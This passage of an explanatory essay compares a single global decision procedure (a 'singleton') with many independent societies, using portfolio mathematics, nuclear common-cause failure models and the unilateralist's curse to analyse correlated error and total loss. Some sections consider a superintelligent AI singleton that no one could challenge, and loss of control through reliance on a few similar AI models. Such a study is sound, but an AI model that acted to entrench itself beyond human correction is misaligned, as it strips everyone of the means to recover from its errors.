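# One global decision-maker or many independent experiments: how correlated error bears on humanity's long-term safety

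## What a single global decision procedure is, and the argument about its mistakes

A singleton is a world order with one decision-making agency at the highest level, strong enough that nobody inside or outside it can threaten its position. The philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced the term and explained it in *What is a Singleton?* (2005). A world government would be the most familiar kind. Philosophers have proposed such arrangements for centuries, often as a cure for war, and others have objected to them for nearly as long. One objection is that a single authority's mistakes would reach the whole world at once, whereas if many societies decided separately, some might escape a mistake that ruined the rest.

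The older debate was mostly about peace and tyranny. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *World Government* (2006), Dante argued in the early fourteenth century that two equal rulers in dispute need a third with authority over both, so humanity needs one monarch. Kant thought that laws lose their force as a government's range grows, and that a universal monarchy would become a "soulless despotism" and then collapse into anarchy. He preferred a federation of free states. Besides this tyranny argument, the entry describes a homogeneity argument that a world government would flatten the differences between peoples.

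The argument from mistakes is separate from both, because it doesn't depend on a cruel ruler or on variety being good in itself. Even a world authority that is honest, humane and better informed than any government so far will be wrong about something sooner or later, and everyone will live under the result.

Some recent writers imagine the authority as an AI. *All Watched Over* (2026), an AI safety researcher's essay published on Windows on Theory, argues that no single entity should be in charge, including the AI itself. In *Two AI Futures to Choose From*, the technologist Ramez Naam contrasts a single ultra-powerful AI, built by whichever trustworthy people got there first, with a world in which almost everyone has access to many powerful models. He thinks history favours the world with many models. But the argument is older than these cases and applies to any single global authority.

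### One procedure without one ruler

By Bostrom's definition, a singleton can prevent any threat, internal or external, to its own existence and supremacy, and can exert effective control over the major features of its domain, including taxation and the allocation of territory. A government of the whole Earth would not count as a singleton if independent space colonies lay within reach, but several singletons could exist in one universe if they were too far apart to affect each other.

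Bostrom's examples of possible singletons include a democratic world republic, a world dictatorship, a friendly superintelligent machine whose plans no other entity could thwart, and a human mind that someone had copied into a computer and enhanced until it dominated the world. Because he uses "agency" broadly, he also includes two cases in which nobody rules. All sufficiently advanced cultures might converge on the same basic values, or a single moral code might spread everywhere because it told its followers to favour one another, which made it in holdouts' interest to join. All these singletons would be able to solve global coordination problems. A wiki entry on the EA Forum, a discussion site of the effective altruism movement, describes the requirement as humanity behaving roughly like a coherent agent.

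"One decision procedure" is therefore a safer term than "one ruler." A decision procedure is the whole method of choosing: the goals, the evidence, the way of weighing it, and the authority to act on the result. Every culture on Earth could come to accept the same values for the same reasons without anyone giving orders. If one of those reasons were bad, every culture would share the mistake, and there would be no dissenting culture that might notice it.

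Many rulers can share part of a decision procedure without forming a singleton, so the number of governments in a world is a poor guide to the number of independent judgements in it. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) describes how this sharing might come about. People hand more and more decisions to a few similar models trained on overlapping data, and the shared mistakes of those models replace the scattered mistakes of many human decision-makers. Governments that all relied on these models could still go to war with one another. They would have much of a singleton's exposure to shared error without its ability to coordinate.

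### Three kinds of world

In a hypothetical case, chemists find a cheap additive that rids drinking water of most disease. The trials go well, but thirty years later, people who grew up drinking it turn out to be infertile.

A *uniform singleton* approves the additive and puts it in all the water. A *singleton with internal variation* also approves it but keeps it out of some provinces to see what happens, or lets the provinces choose. In a *plural world*, several societies decide for themselves and none can overrule all the others. Some adopt the additive at once, some cannot afford it, and one refuses it because a rival country invented it, which is a bad reason but still saves people.

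An internally diverse singleton could look much like a plural world to the people living in it. Bostrom insists that a singleton need not be monolithic. It could contain an enormous variety of independent agents with their own goals, as a liberal democratic state does, and its inhabitants or their representatives could choose its policies. A superintelligent singleton might be almost undetectable in daily life, enforcing a few background conditions such as security and leaving the rest alone. It might use evolutionary algorithms (methods that generate many variants and keep the successful ones) to increase its internal diversity, if that served its goals.

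The difference is that a society in a plural world can refuse the additive on its own authority, while a province under a singleton goes untreated only because the central authority allows it, and that authority could reverse its decision. LessWrong's *Singleton* describes the arrangement as diverse forms of organisation that function within strict limits. An error in those limits would affect every province, unlike an error in one province's policy. If the authority forbids a technology that all the provinces will later need, their variety in other respects will not help them.

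### Errors, bad luck and bad values

In this argument, an *error* is a choice that goes wrong because the decision procedure relied on a false belief, neglected evidence, or weighed evidence badly. A surgeon who operates at a known and reasonable risk of one in a thousand, and loses the patient, may have chosen well, so the death alone doesn't show an error. An error also need not be anybody's fault. The people who approved the additive believed something false, though they may have run every test they knew of.

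Bad luck still plays some part in the comparison, though. If a world authority takes a sound gamble once on behalf of everybody, the same outcome falls on everyone.

Bad values are harder to separate from error. The economist Robin Hanson had long worried that a world government might rot, destroy its own civilisation or forbid the colonisation of space. In *Beware Competent World Govt*, published on Overcoming Bias, he adds a case he had missed, a world government that is competent and "mal-valued". His example is futarchy, his proposal for a system in which people vote on goals and betting markets choose the policies most likely to achieve them. If such a government's goal were to last as long as possible while pleasing its residents, it might be very good at preventing rivals even as its population dwindled in comfort toward extinction.

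That government makes no mistake by its own standards. It could run any number of experiments and would judge them all by the wrong measure. Independent trials are good at exposing false beliefs but much less good at correcting the goals of whoever reads the results. The argument is therefore best understood as being about error in the narrower sense of false belief, even though a world that collectively commits to bad values is vulnerable in the same way.

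Errors also differ in whether anyone can recover from them. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Bostrom defines the devastation of civilisation as a destructive event at least as bad as the death of 15 per cent of the world's population, now more than a billion people, or a fall of more than half in global output that lasts over a decade. Such an event would still be far less severe than what he calls an existential catastrophe, the extinction of Earth-originating intelligent life or the permanent blighting of its prospects. The diversity argument depends on roughly the same distinction, between failures that allow recovery and a *total loss*, which leaves no surviving society from which recovery could start.

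A total loss need not kill everyone. Bostrom suggests that a singleton with good enough surveillance and mind-control technology might remain stable forever. If such an order were stagnant or oppressive, its billions of inhabitants would be alive but would have nowhere to begin a recovery. A plague that killed half of humanity and left twenty functioning countries would kill far more people, but humanity could recover from it.

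### The basket

Bostrom writes in his note that smaller units such as states can go bad, but if a singleton goes bad, a whole civilisation goes bad: "All the eggs are in one basket." He then lists the processes that limit some kinds of failure in a less coordinated world.

States compete, so others may overtake one that stagnates or adopts a ruinous economic system. Hanson argues in Overcoming Bias' *World Government Risks Collective Suicide* that when a power destroys itself, others tend to take over its place and resources. Other states may also intervene or invade, as the Allies did against Nazi Germany. People can also leave. The legal scholar Ilya Somin puts most weight on this in the Cato Institute's *Cosmopolitan Case Against World Government*, because emigrating changes which government a person lives under, and a single vote almost never does. Over time, technology and science from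 elsewhere also reach the failing state.

Finally, flourishing societies elsewhere can inspire reform or revolution in the bad state. Somin credits the West's example with an important part in the fall of communism in Eastern Europe. The economist Bryan Caplan, writing at Econlib (2005), argues that a totalitarian state that shares the world with free ones must either expose its future leaders to demoralising outside influences or fall dangerously behind its rivals. A regime without rivals doesn't face that choice, which is why Caplan considers movement toward world government the great political danger.

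This list combines two kinds of protection. When one state fails, the others remain standing, which limits the damage. They can then pressure, rescue or teach the failed state, which repairs some of the damage. Both protections work only if the other states have not made the same mistake. If every state has adopted the same ruinous economic system, no state overtakes the others and people have nowhere better to emigrate to. Influence between states can also do harm, as when the example of Mussolini's success encouraged Hitler.

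Bostrom says that none of these mechanisms would operate in a bad singleton. In the 2019 paper he describes a world order under global governance as having a "single point of failure". If a pernicious ideology or a special interest captured the government, the regime might never permit the experiments that could reveal a better way. But in a parenthesis in the earlier note, he adds that a good singleton might deliberately maintain an internal ecology of different societies, with regional diversity, to reduce the hazard. He does not say how well this would work, although the force of the argument depends on it.

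### The argument in five premises

Bostrom thinks it more likely than not that a singleton will eventually form, and he gives reasons for wanting a good one. He does not draw a conclusion from the basket passage, but others use considerations like his to make the following argument.

1. Under one decision procedure, an error in the procedure reaches everyone.
2. The errors of separate decision-makers are less correlated: they occur together less often than the errors of a single procedure applied everywhere.
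3. Losing everything at once is worse than the same expected loss spread out across places and times.
4. A single procedure is not so much safer in other ways that it makes up for this.
5. A single procedure cannot obtain equal independence by varying itself.

Therefore, as far as humanity's long-term safety goes, a plural world is better than a singleton.

Premises 1 to 3 give a reason against a singleton. Under premise 4, nothing outweighs that reason, and under premise 5, a singleton could not escape it. The conclusion concerns a singleton that already exists. It does not cover the downsides of creating or preventing one, and Bostrom warns that either attempt could be dangerous.

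Premise 1 looks close to a definition, but it could fail for a singleton that decided very little. Bostrom's unobtrusive machine, which keeps the peace and does nothing else, could make errors that reach everyone in security policy, but not in agriculture, for example. If most real singletons were like that, the argument would apply only to security policy, though a single error there could be fatal.

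If separate societies instead make the same mistakes, because they read the same science, copy the same fashions or consult the same machines, then premise 2 is false. The plural world would only appear safer, and the case against a singleton would lose its main support. However, the premise requires only that errors be "less correlated", not fully independent. The less correlated they are, the more protection a plural world offers.

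The argument depends on premise 3, however independent the societies are. A one per cent chance of losing all eight billion people has the same expected toll as the certain loss of eighty million. Similarly, if each society's own chance of ruin stays fixed, the correlation between failures affects only whether the losses arrive together, not the expected number of ruined societies. Someone who cares only about the expected toll among people now alive therefore has no reason, on this ground, to prefer many decision-makers to one. Correlation matters once survivors count for something extra, because they can rebuild, help the others, or have descendants.

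Defenders of a singleton are most likely to attack premise 4. Several independent powers can ruin one another through arms races and similar failures of coordination, and Bostrom's *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* considers technologies so destructive that a world with weak policing and weak global governance would almost certainly be devastated by default. A reader who commented on Naam's essay put it more bluntly, asking us to imagine a wonderful diversity of nuclear, biological and chemical weapons. If such dangers are large enough, a single point of failure may be worth accepting. Somin replies in the Cato Institute essay that agreement among a few major powers can handle most such problems, citing the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty that curbed ozone-depleting pollution.

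Greater competence would not by itself make a single world authority safe either. In *Dangers of Competent Governance*, on Overcoming Bias, Hanson argues that better governance would widen the gap between societies with adaptive goals and those with harmful ones, since each would achieve its goals faster. He expects this wider variation to be beneficial in the long run, but that benefit depends on selection among several societies, which a singleton would rule out.

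How far the conclusion extends depends on Premise 5. If the premise is false, the argument still counts against a uniform singleton, but a varied one might combine the protection of many experiments with the benefits of coordination, which would make it safer than either a uniform singleton or many independent experiments. There are some initial reasons to doubt that it could. *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* (2026) treats polycentric government, in which many centres hold authority, as the strongest structural protection against correlated failure, and notes that it is in tension with a unified top tier. Somin observes that the central governments of federations tend to gain power over time, above all in crises. Neither point shows that deliberate variation must fail to provide the protection of many experiments. The premise could also be partly false. A singleton might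 be able to vary its farming and schools but not the judgement it uses to interpret the results.

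## What correlation does to the risk of losing everything

The argument against a singleton depends on how failures combine, and the mathematics of investment provides a way to measure this. A species split among many societies is in much the same position as an investor who splits money among many holdings. Some holdings will do badly, and the danger is that they all do badly at once.

### How far numbers can help

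Suppose there are n societies of equal size, whose outcomes over the next decade all have the same variance, s², and every pair of outcomes has the same correlation, r. (Variance is the average squared distance between an outcome and its expected value, so a high variance means wide swings.) If r is 0, knowing one society's outcome doesn't help predict another's, while if r is 1, all the societies prosper or fail together.

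Humanity's outcome is the average of the n outcomes. To find its variance, pair every society with every society, itself included, add up what the pairs contribute, and divide by n². Each of the n societies paired with itself contributes s². Each of the n(n − 1) pairings of two different societies contributes rs². The result is:

variance = [ns² + n(n − 1)rs²] / n² = s²[1/n + (1 − 1/n)r]

The variance can be written as s²[r + (1 − r)/n], where n is the number of societies. When r = 0, this reduces to s²/n, which approaches zero as n grows. When r is positive, the variance never falls below rs², however large n becomes.

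In *Portfolio Selection*, the paper that founded modern portfolio theory, Markowitz (1952) rejected the idea that an investor could average away nearly all risk by holding enough securities, because the securities' returns are too closely related. In *Markowitz Revisited*, Markowitz (1976) called this limit on diversification the "law of the average covariance."

The limit is easier to grasp as an effective number, the number of fully independent societies that would give the same protection. Since m independent societies would have a variance of s²/m, setting that equal to the variance above gives:

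effective number = n / [1 + (n − 1)r]

If 200 societies, roughly the number of countries today, have independent outcomes, their effective number is 200. At a correlation of 0.1, which most people would call weak, it is about 9.6, and at 0.3 it is about 3.3. Adding more societies would hardly help, because the effective number can't exceed 1/r, where r is the correlation. At a correlation of 0.1, the first ten societies have an effective number of 5.3, and the other 190 add only 4.3.

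Twenty societies with a correlation of 0.1 have an effective number of 6.9, about twice that of 200 societies with a correlation of 0.3. Anyone who wants the protection of a plural world should therefore care more about how independently societies decide than about how many there are.

### Why it matters that losses come together

If each of 200 societies has a 1 per cent chance of failing in a decade, the expected number of failures is two, however strongly the failures are correlated. If the failures are independent, a decade typically brings a few or none. If they are perfectly correlated, there is a 99 per cent chance that no society fails in a given decade and a 1 per cent chance that all 200 do.

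Markowitz pointed out that an investor who cared only about expected return would put everything into the security where it was highest, and if several tied, any mixture of them would be equally good. He rejected that rule because diversification is "both observed and sensible", and proposed that investors also treat variance as undesirable. That may be reasonable advice for investors, but premise 3, that losing everything at once is worse, is about humanity and needs its own justification.

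Variety may only make matters worse unless shared errors do extra harm. In *Algorithmic Monoculture in Machine Learning-based Site-Specific Fertilizer Recommendation*, Belgaid (2026) modelled farms that each take advice from one of several machine-learning models. Mistakes peculiar to one farm average out across many farms, but mistakes built into a model persist however many farms use it. When Belgaid heavily penalised errors that farms made together, mixing the models reduced the total modelled loss in all five Moroccan cereal systems. Without that penalty, spreading farms evenly across the models increased the loss, because some farms got less accurate advice with no offsetting benefit. Belgaid chose the size of the penalty for illustration, so the result shows how the reasoning works but doesn't estimate how much real farms would gain.

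When societies all fail together, they also leave nobody to repair the damage. If a water additive caused infertility, a single country that had refused it could resettle its neighbors' emptying lands.

This reason should matter even to someone who values outcomes in proportion to their size, so that two billion good lives are exactly twice as valuable as one billion. Imagine two societies of equal size, each with a 10 per cent chance of destruction this century. If their fates are perfectly correlated, there is a 90 per cent chance that both survive and a 10 per cent chance that neither does. If their fates are independent, there is an 81 per cent chance that both survive, an 18 per cent chance that exactly one does, and a 1 per cent chance that neither does. The expected number of surviving societies is 1.8 in both cases.

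If ten more centuries follow without disaster and each surviving society stays the same size, the expected total is 18 society-centuries in both cases, and the strict proportionalist remains indifferent. But if a lone survivor soon resettles the empty half of the world, its future is almost as large as that of two survivors, about 20 society-centuries. The expected total is then still 18 for the correlated pair but about 19.8 for the independent pair. The proportionalist now prefers independence, even without any dislike of risk.

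The preference depends on counting future people, on their lives being worth having, and on survivors being able to rebuild. A few thousand people on an island might not be able to, in which case losing everybody else would amount to losing everything. The preference also depends on how long the rebuilt world would last. *The Time of Perils and a World System of Governance* (Jebari and Adler, 2025) cites the philosopher Toby Ord's estimate of a one in six chance of extinction or irreversible collapse this century. If the risk stayed at that level, it would reach 84 per cent over a thousand years, and humanity could expect only about five more centuries on average. Survivors would still be worth having, but they would not lead to an almost endless future. Jebari and Adler accept the philosopher David Thorstad's complaint that writers who expect the risk to fall permanently have seldom defended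 that claim, and they try to defend it.

### One small shared cause

Variance measures how widely losses swing, which is very different from the chance of losing everything. Samuelson (1967), in *General Proof that Diversification Pays*, already saw many reasons to be dissatisfied with analyses that use only the mean and variance.

Suppose ten societies each have an independent 1 per cent chance of failing in any decade, and the survivors replace any failed society before the decade ends. Humanity then loses everything only if all ten fail in the same decade. The chance of that is 0.01 to the tenth power, or one in 10²⁰ per decade.

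*Indefinite survival through backup copies* (Sandberg and Armstrong, 2012) calculates the risk for anything that survives by keeping copies of itself. If each of N independent copies has a chance µ of being destroyed in a given period, the chance of losing them all in that period is µ^N. No fixed number of copies is enough to last forever, because even a tiny constant risk approaches certainty over time. But the number of copies only needs to grow with the logarithm of time, so doubling it squares how long the copies can be expected to last.

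Much of the reduction in risk comes from replacing failed societies. If nobody replaced them, the chance that all ten would be gone after a thousand years would be about 1 per cent, rather than about one in 10¹⁸. Survivors are therefore valuable because they can resettle places where other societies have failed, which also helps ensure that a world of many societies continues to have survivors.

Now let a small part of the risk come from a common cause, a single factor that makes all the societies fail together. Nuclear engineers face the same problem with backup pumps and generators. A handbook from the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, the NRC's *Risk Assessment of Operational Events* (2025), describes a simple way of handling it, the beta-factor model. This divides a component's total chance of failure, Q, into an individual part and a shared part:

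Q = (1 − β)Q + βQ

The model includes individual causes, which disable one component, and shared causes, which disable the whole group. It leaves out causes in between, such as one that disables three components out of ten.

Let β be 1 per cent. Each society's chance of failing in a decade is still 1 per cent, but a hundredth of that chance, or one in 10,000, now comes from something that would strike all ten. The chance of total loss in a decade becomes:

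0.0001 + 0.0099¹⁰ ≈ 0.0001

The second term is smaller than one in 10²⁰, so virtually all the risk comes from the shared cause. Total loss is now about 10¹⁶ times more likely, even though no society has become more dangerous to live in. Adding ten more societies would leave the risk at one in 10,000, but halving the probability of the shared cause would halve it.

The effective number does not reflect this. The ten societies in the example are only as well protected against total loss as two fully independent societies, which would also have a one in 10,000 chance of failing together. Yet the earlier formula gives the ten an effective number of 9.2, because the correlation between any two societies' failures is only about 0.01.

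The risk also depends heavily on whether the shared cause reaches everyone. Sandberg and Armstrong consider a population in which some copies share one fate and the rest are independent. If five of the ten societies formed a bloc that always survived or perished together, there would still be six separate chances of survival, and the risk of total loss would be one in 10¹² per decade. On this measure, a bloc that merges half the world's judgement is far less dangerous than a minor mistake shared by the whole world. Sandberg and Armstrong expect such universal risks to dominate in reality, and once they do, they see no advantage in making more copies.

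A shared part of 1 per cent is realistic, at least for pumps. *Common-Cause Failure Parameter Estimates with Causal Alpha Factor Model* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that in pairs of motor-driven pumps at US nuclear plants, about 1.07 per cent of failures to start disabled both pumps. The share was about 1.5 per cent for failures from design, construction or manufacture, and about 3.5 per cent for those from environmental causes such as debris or extreme temperatures. Across all types of equipment, the recorded number of shared failures fell from about 33 a year in 1997–2001 to about three a year in 2017–2020. This would be encouraging if it meant that engineers could find and remove shared causes.

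Nobody has comparable records for whole societies. Because societies trade, read the same science and imitate one another, the shared part of their risk could well be much larger than it is for two pumps.

### When a singleton would be safer

These results let us state what a singleton would have to achieve. Let f be the chance per decade that a uniform singleton makes a fatal error. Let c be the chance per decade that a plural world suffers a disaster that reaches every society, whether through a shared mistake, a common shock, or spread from one society to all the others. Let q be the chance that a given society fails from causes of its own. Dangers that are equally likely to destroy either kind of world cancel out of the comparison.

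A singleton's chance of total loss is then f, and that of a plural world with n societies is approximately c + qⁿ. The singleton is safer if:

f < c + qⁿ

Even if each of ten societies had a 10 per cent chance of failing on its own each decade, the chance of all ten doing so in the same decade, qⁿ, would be one in ten billion. That is small enough to ignore in practice, which leaves the condition f < c. Considering only the risk of total loss, a singleton is safer only if its chance of fatal error (f) is lower than the chance of a disaster that reaches every society in a plural world (c).

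How well each separate society is governed now makes almost no difference to the comparison. Ten badly run societies are very unlikely to all fail together as long as they are badly run in different ways and can't destroy one another. Defenders of a singleton therefore have to show more than that it would make fewer mistakes than existing states do. In the worked example, each society fails once in a hundred decades on average, and all of them fail together once in 10,000 decades. To match that joint failure rate, the singleton would have to be a hundred times as reliable as a typical society. If half of each society's risk came from shared causes, the singleton would only have to be twice as reliable.

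Markowitz allowed that one security might have a yield so much higher and a variance so much lower than the rest that an investor should hold nothing else. A single global decision-maker might conceivably be like that, but it would have to be extraordinarily good.

A singleton has no neighbours to rescue it, so some errors that a state would survive would be fatal to it and belong in f. But its reserves would be larger than any state's, which would make errors less likely to be fatal.

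The most direct way to defend a singleton is to argue that c is large. Jebari and Adler argue that a world system of governance would reduce the chance of extinction by preventing wars between great powers, ending their arms races and making cooperation easier. This category is broader than a singleton, since it includes a voluntary union of sovereign states. They admit that the size of the reduction is hard to predict. Ord's estimate of one in six per century is about 1.8 per cent per decade. If all of that risk came from disasters that a singleton would prevent, a singleton with a lower rate of fatal error would be safer, but some of the risk would presumably remain under any form of government. Jebari and Adler also answer four objections, including that such a system might be unstable or arrive too late, but none of the four is that the system might make a fatal mistake. Their case addresses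 only c, and the comparison also needs an estimate of f.

The condition also leaves out every loss short of total. If ten societies each had a 10 per cent chance of failing per decade, one would be lost every decade on average, which would be a horror even if humanity as a whole were almost certain to continue. Anyone who gives weight to those victims may accept a slightly higher chance of total loss in return for fewer victims.

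### A trillion years of safe moods

A rate of fatal error that looks negligible over a decade may be serious over an immense future. Robin Hanson makes this argument in *World Government Risks Collective Suicide*, on Overcoming Bias. He begins with a person whose mood changes every month and who dies in any month when it turns suicidal. To live 83 years, that person needs about a thousand safe months in a row. Having an internally divided mind helps, because the part of a person that may want to die in many months is rarely a majority.

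Hanson argues that a state in a nuclear stand-off lasts only as long as nobody who can launch its weapons falls into a suicidal mood, or one of a thousand other moods that lead to the same end through misjudgement. The risk rises with the number of people who can launch and with how often their moods change. Once a power is large enough for its suicide to bring down civilisation, its moods endanger everybody. If a world government's mood changed once a second, it would need about 10²⁰ safe moods in a row to last a trillion years. Hanson's tentative best guess is that this kind of central suicide, whether deliberate or the indirect result of "broken thinking", is the largest filter ahead of humanity, meaning the obstacle most likely to stop a civilisation from lasting.

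The arithmetic holds if each mood is an independent draw with the same chance, p, of being fatal. The chance of surviving T draws is then (1 − p)^T. Over 10²⁰ draws, a p of one in 10²⁰ gives a 37 per cent chance of survival, and one in 10¹⁸ gives almost none. But the draws may not be independent, and p may not be the same for each.

The risk per century may not stay constant. Suppose it is 10 per cent in the first century and halves every century after. The chance of surviving forever is then about 81 per cent. At a constant 10 per cent, the chance of lasting even a hundred centuries is about 0.003 per cent. Sandberg and Armstrong prove more generally that if the risk declines fast enough, there is a chance of surviving forever even without extra copies. A world government that learned from its near misses might achieve such a decline. Hanson expects moods to change more and more often, which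 would raise the risk per century if each change brought the same danger, but he doesn't show that it would.

Moods are also not independent draws. A reader replied on Overcoming Bias that governments don't flip at random to extremes. Their moods move more like a random walk in which various forces push back, so a well-designed government would be far less likely to reach a suicidal state than Hanson suggests. A simple model shows how much this pull toward normal could matter. Suppose that a government's mood follows a bell curve and has one independent chance a year to turn fatal. If fatal moods lie five standard deviations from normal, one arrives every 3.5 million years on average, and the government will not last a trillion years. If they lie ten standard deviations away, the average wait is about 10²³ years, and the government will very probably last a trillion years.

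Nobody knows which figure is closer to the truth, or whether political extremes are as rare as a bell curve implies. Some of the pull toward normal now comes from rivals, foreign critics and the example of better-run neighbours. A singleton would have to replace these with courts, elections or other institutions of its own, and if what counts as normal drifted over the centuries, those institutions might drift with it.

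The same reply pointed out that fatal policies take time to enact. In the United States, a new mood has to last about four years to produce a majority in Congress. A mood that lasts a second, or even a month, would pass before anyone could act on it, so Hanson's 10²⁰ moods are not 10²⁰ separate opportunities for disaster. This protection depends on procedures that slow drastic action, and a nuclear launch today takes only minutes. But a government with no foreign enemies would have less need to keep weapons that ready.

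Delay protects much less well against error. A false belief can stay popular for decades and survive every election in that time. The water additive would do so, because it would look like a great success for thirty years. The replies therefore weaken Hanson's argument about moods more than his broader worry about broken thinking, which is closer to the argument from mistakes.

A plural world would also struggle to survive for a trillion years. With a shared risk of one in 10,000 per decade, the expected time to total loss in the plural world of the worked example is about 100,000 years. Competition and replacement can make up for the suicide of single powers, but not for a disaster that reaches all of them. Hanson therefore claims the advantage only for a "sufficiently decentralized" world, in which other powers outlive the one that destroys itself. The present world may not qualify. According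 to a reply to his post, most historical mass suicides were by communities that had lost a battle and preferred death to capture, and a losing side with American or Russian nuclear weapons might try to take everyone else with it. The reply suggested reducing the number of actors with that capability, which a world government could do.

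## When many independent actors are the greater danger

If a country ruins its soil or its currency, it mostly harms itself, and other countries can carry on and perhaps help. A plural world's protection depends on failures staying contained like this. But if a laboratory in one country releases a virus that kills everyone, it won't matter that 199 other governments had banned the experiment. With risks like this, each additional independent society is one more place where the disaster could begin.

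### The best, the sum and the worst

In the 1980s the economist Jack Hirshleifer distinguished three ways that the efforts of many actors can combine into a result they all share.

In a *best-actor* case, the most successful actor decides the result for everyone. If an asteroid were heading for Earth, one successful deflection would be enough, even if every other attempt failed. If ten space agencies each had a 30 per cent chance of success, and their chances of failure were independent, there would be a 97 per cent chance that at least one would succeed.

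In a *sum* case, the contributions add up and no single one matters much. Climate change, for example, depends on total greenhouse emissions. Bostrom imagines an action that saves each person a small share of their annual income but would devastate civilisation if half of humanity took it. He thinks a saving of less than 1 per cent might tempt that many people. Independent choices give little protection. Differences between individuals average out across billions of people, but the average contribution is still too high because each person keeps the whole saving and bears almost none of the harm.

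In a *worst-actor* case, the least careful actor determines the outcome for everyone. Hirshleifer's example was an island whose residents each build one stretch of the sea wall. The sea comes in at the lowest stretch, so building the others higher gives no extra protection. The fatal virus is also a worst-actor case.

If failures stay contained, humanity's survival is a best-actor case, because one surviving society is enough for a recovery. If each of n societies has a chance q of failing, the chance of losing everything is qⁿ, as before. If a single failure is fatal to all, the chance is 1 − (1 − q)ⁿ, which grows with n instead of shrinking.

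### Two hundred laboratories

If 200 independent actors each have a 1 per cent chance of releasing something fatal to everyone, the chance that none of them does is 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 13 per cent. That leaves about an 87 per cent chance of disaster. To bring the total down to 1 per cent, each actor would have to cut its chance to about one in 20,000.

Positive correlation lowers the 87 per cent chance of disaster. As with the 200 societies in the earlier example, the expected number of failures stays at two, but they are more likely to happen together. This lowers the risk because one release is enough to kill everyone, and any others do no further harm. If the mistakes are perfectly correlated, either all 200 releases happen or none do, and the chance of disaster is only 1 per cent.

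However, the correlation has to be nearly complete to help much. If half of each actor's risk comes from a cause that affects all 200 at once, the chance of disaster is still about 63 per cent. Even if 99 per cent of the risk is shared, the chance is about 3 per cent, three times that of a single actor. A tiny independent risk thus removes much of the benefit of acting alike, just as a tiny shared cause removed most of the protection of having many societies when failures were contained. A common safety rule therefore helps mainly by making each laboratory safer, and much less by making the laboratories similar.

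Real societies can fail in both ways. Suppose each has a 10 per cent chance per decade of collapsing on its own, and a one in 10,000 chance of starting something that kills everybody. The risk of total loss per decade is then about 10 per cent with one society, 1 per cent with two and 0.05 per cent with four. After that it rises, to 0.1 per cent with ten societies and 2 per cent with 200. These figures are invented, but the pattern is fairly general. The first few societies provide most of the protection, while each added society raises the chance that one of them kills everybody.

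### The unilateralist's curse

None of these actors needs to be reckless or selfish. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) describes twenty nations that could each cool the Earth by releasing sulphate particles into the air. Nineteen decide against it. The twentieth estimates that the benefits exceed the costs and goes ahead, and the whole planet cools by almost a degree.

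Their model shows why such a nation is likely to exist. Suppose the project's true value is −1, where a value below zero means it does more harm than good. Each nation estimates this value with an independent error drawn from a bell curve with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 1. A nation acts if its estimate is above zero, which happens when its error is greater than 1. The probability of this is about 16 per cent for each nation. The chance that at least one nation acts is 29 per cent with two nations, just under 50 per cent with four, and 97 per cent with twenty.

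Errors in either direction are equally likely, but an error that makes a bad project look worse changes nothing, because that nation would have refrained anyway. Only the highest of the twenty estimates matters, and it tends to lie further above the truth as the number of estimates grows. If the nations acted on the average of their estimates instead, they would wrongly go ahead only about four times in a million. If they all relied on a single shared estimate, they would do so 16 per cent of the time, which is worse than averaging but far better than acting separately.

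The curse also works in reverse when any one actor can block a project. Bostrom and colleagues cite treaties that every signatory must ratify and the vetoes of the UN Security Council's five permanent members. If a project's true value is +1 and all twenty nations must consent, each will consent 84 per cent of the time, and the project will go ahead only 3 per cent of the time. A rule of universal consent therefore prevents bad projects but also blocks nearly all the good ones.

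In the mid-nineteenth century, Australia had almost no rabbits in the wild, though many people could have introduced them. In 1859 a wealthy grazier, Thomas Austin, imported a dozen or two from England, reportedly thinking that a few could do little harm and would provide "a touch of home". Their descendants destroyed large areas of farmland.

Independent actors can sometimes avoid the unilateralist's curse without a single ruler, by demanding stronger evidence before they act alone or by agreeing to follow a majority vote. In 1974 American microbiologists adopted a moratorium on recombinant DNA research, which combines genes from different organisms, and it held until a conference at Asilomar agreed on guidelines the following February. Such agreements work only if everyone capable of acting keeps to them. National laws may only shift the problem from individuals to nations, because the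 most permissive nation then decides for the world.

Bostrom and colleagues admit that their advice looks doubtful against the historical record, since much of what we now call progress began with people who defied their peers. *The Unilateralist's “Curse” Is Mostly Good* cites this admission. Bostrom and colleagues suggest that successful defiance may be more memorable than failed defiance, and that past scholars may have been so deferential that some excess boldness was useful. The record is also skewed by a selection effect. A unilateral act that killed everyone would have left no one to record it, so the record would look favourable even if such acts carried a serious risk. Most celebrated dissent also put little at risk for humanity as a whole. Daniel Ellsberg could have been badly wrong to leak the Pentagon Papers, the secret American history of the Vietnam War, without endangering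 the species.

### Arms races and wars

States that care mainly about their own safety can endanger one another even when they judge the facts correctly. The nuclear arms race between the United States and the Soviet Union peaked at about 70,000 warheads in 1986. Many strategists think missile submarines made the stand-off safer, because neither side could hope to escape retaliation by destroying the other's submarines in a first strike.

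Bostrom asks us to imagine that submarines had been easy to track and missile launches hard to detect. Whichever side struck first would have survived almost unharmed. Even if neither side wanted a war, each would have a reason to strike first, because the other might strike out of fear, and each would know that the other had the same reason. Better information about the weapons would not remove the danger, and neither would more independent thinking, because each side's reasoning would already be sound.

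Rivalry can also push states into gambles they would refuse if they were alone. In 1942 the physicist Edward Teller worried that a nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere. Calculations showed that it would not, and the first test confirmed this in 1945. In Bostrom's variation, the calculations leave a 1 per cent chance of ignition, and ten more years of study would settle the question. The leaders of the Manhattan Project would have wanted to wait, but they might have gone ahead for fear that Hitler would not be deterred by a 1 per cent risk of destroying the world.

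Wars and arms races are shared causes of failure that exist because there are several powers. They can make states fail together even if the states share no beliefs, since each reacts to the others. A singleton would remove this danger between states, though it could still have a civil war.

Decades of negotiation brought the superpowers only limited disarmament, even though, by Bostrom's account, eliminating all or most nuclear weapons could have greatly reduced the risk and saved more than ten trillion dollars.

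### The vulnerable world

Nuclear weapons are hard to make. Bostrom imagines a world in which anyone could make one from a battery, some metal and two sheets of glass, so the threat would come from individuals as well as states. He thinks it plausible that more than one person in a million would commit mass destruction and could not be deterred, which is more than 8,000 people today.

He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most have been white, meaning beneficial, and some grey. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. His *vulnerable world hypothesis* is that continued technological development will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely unless the world leaves its "semi-anarchic default condition." This condition has three features:

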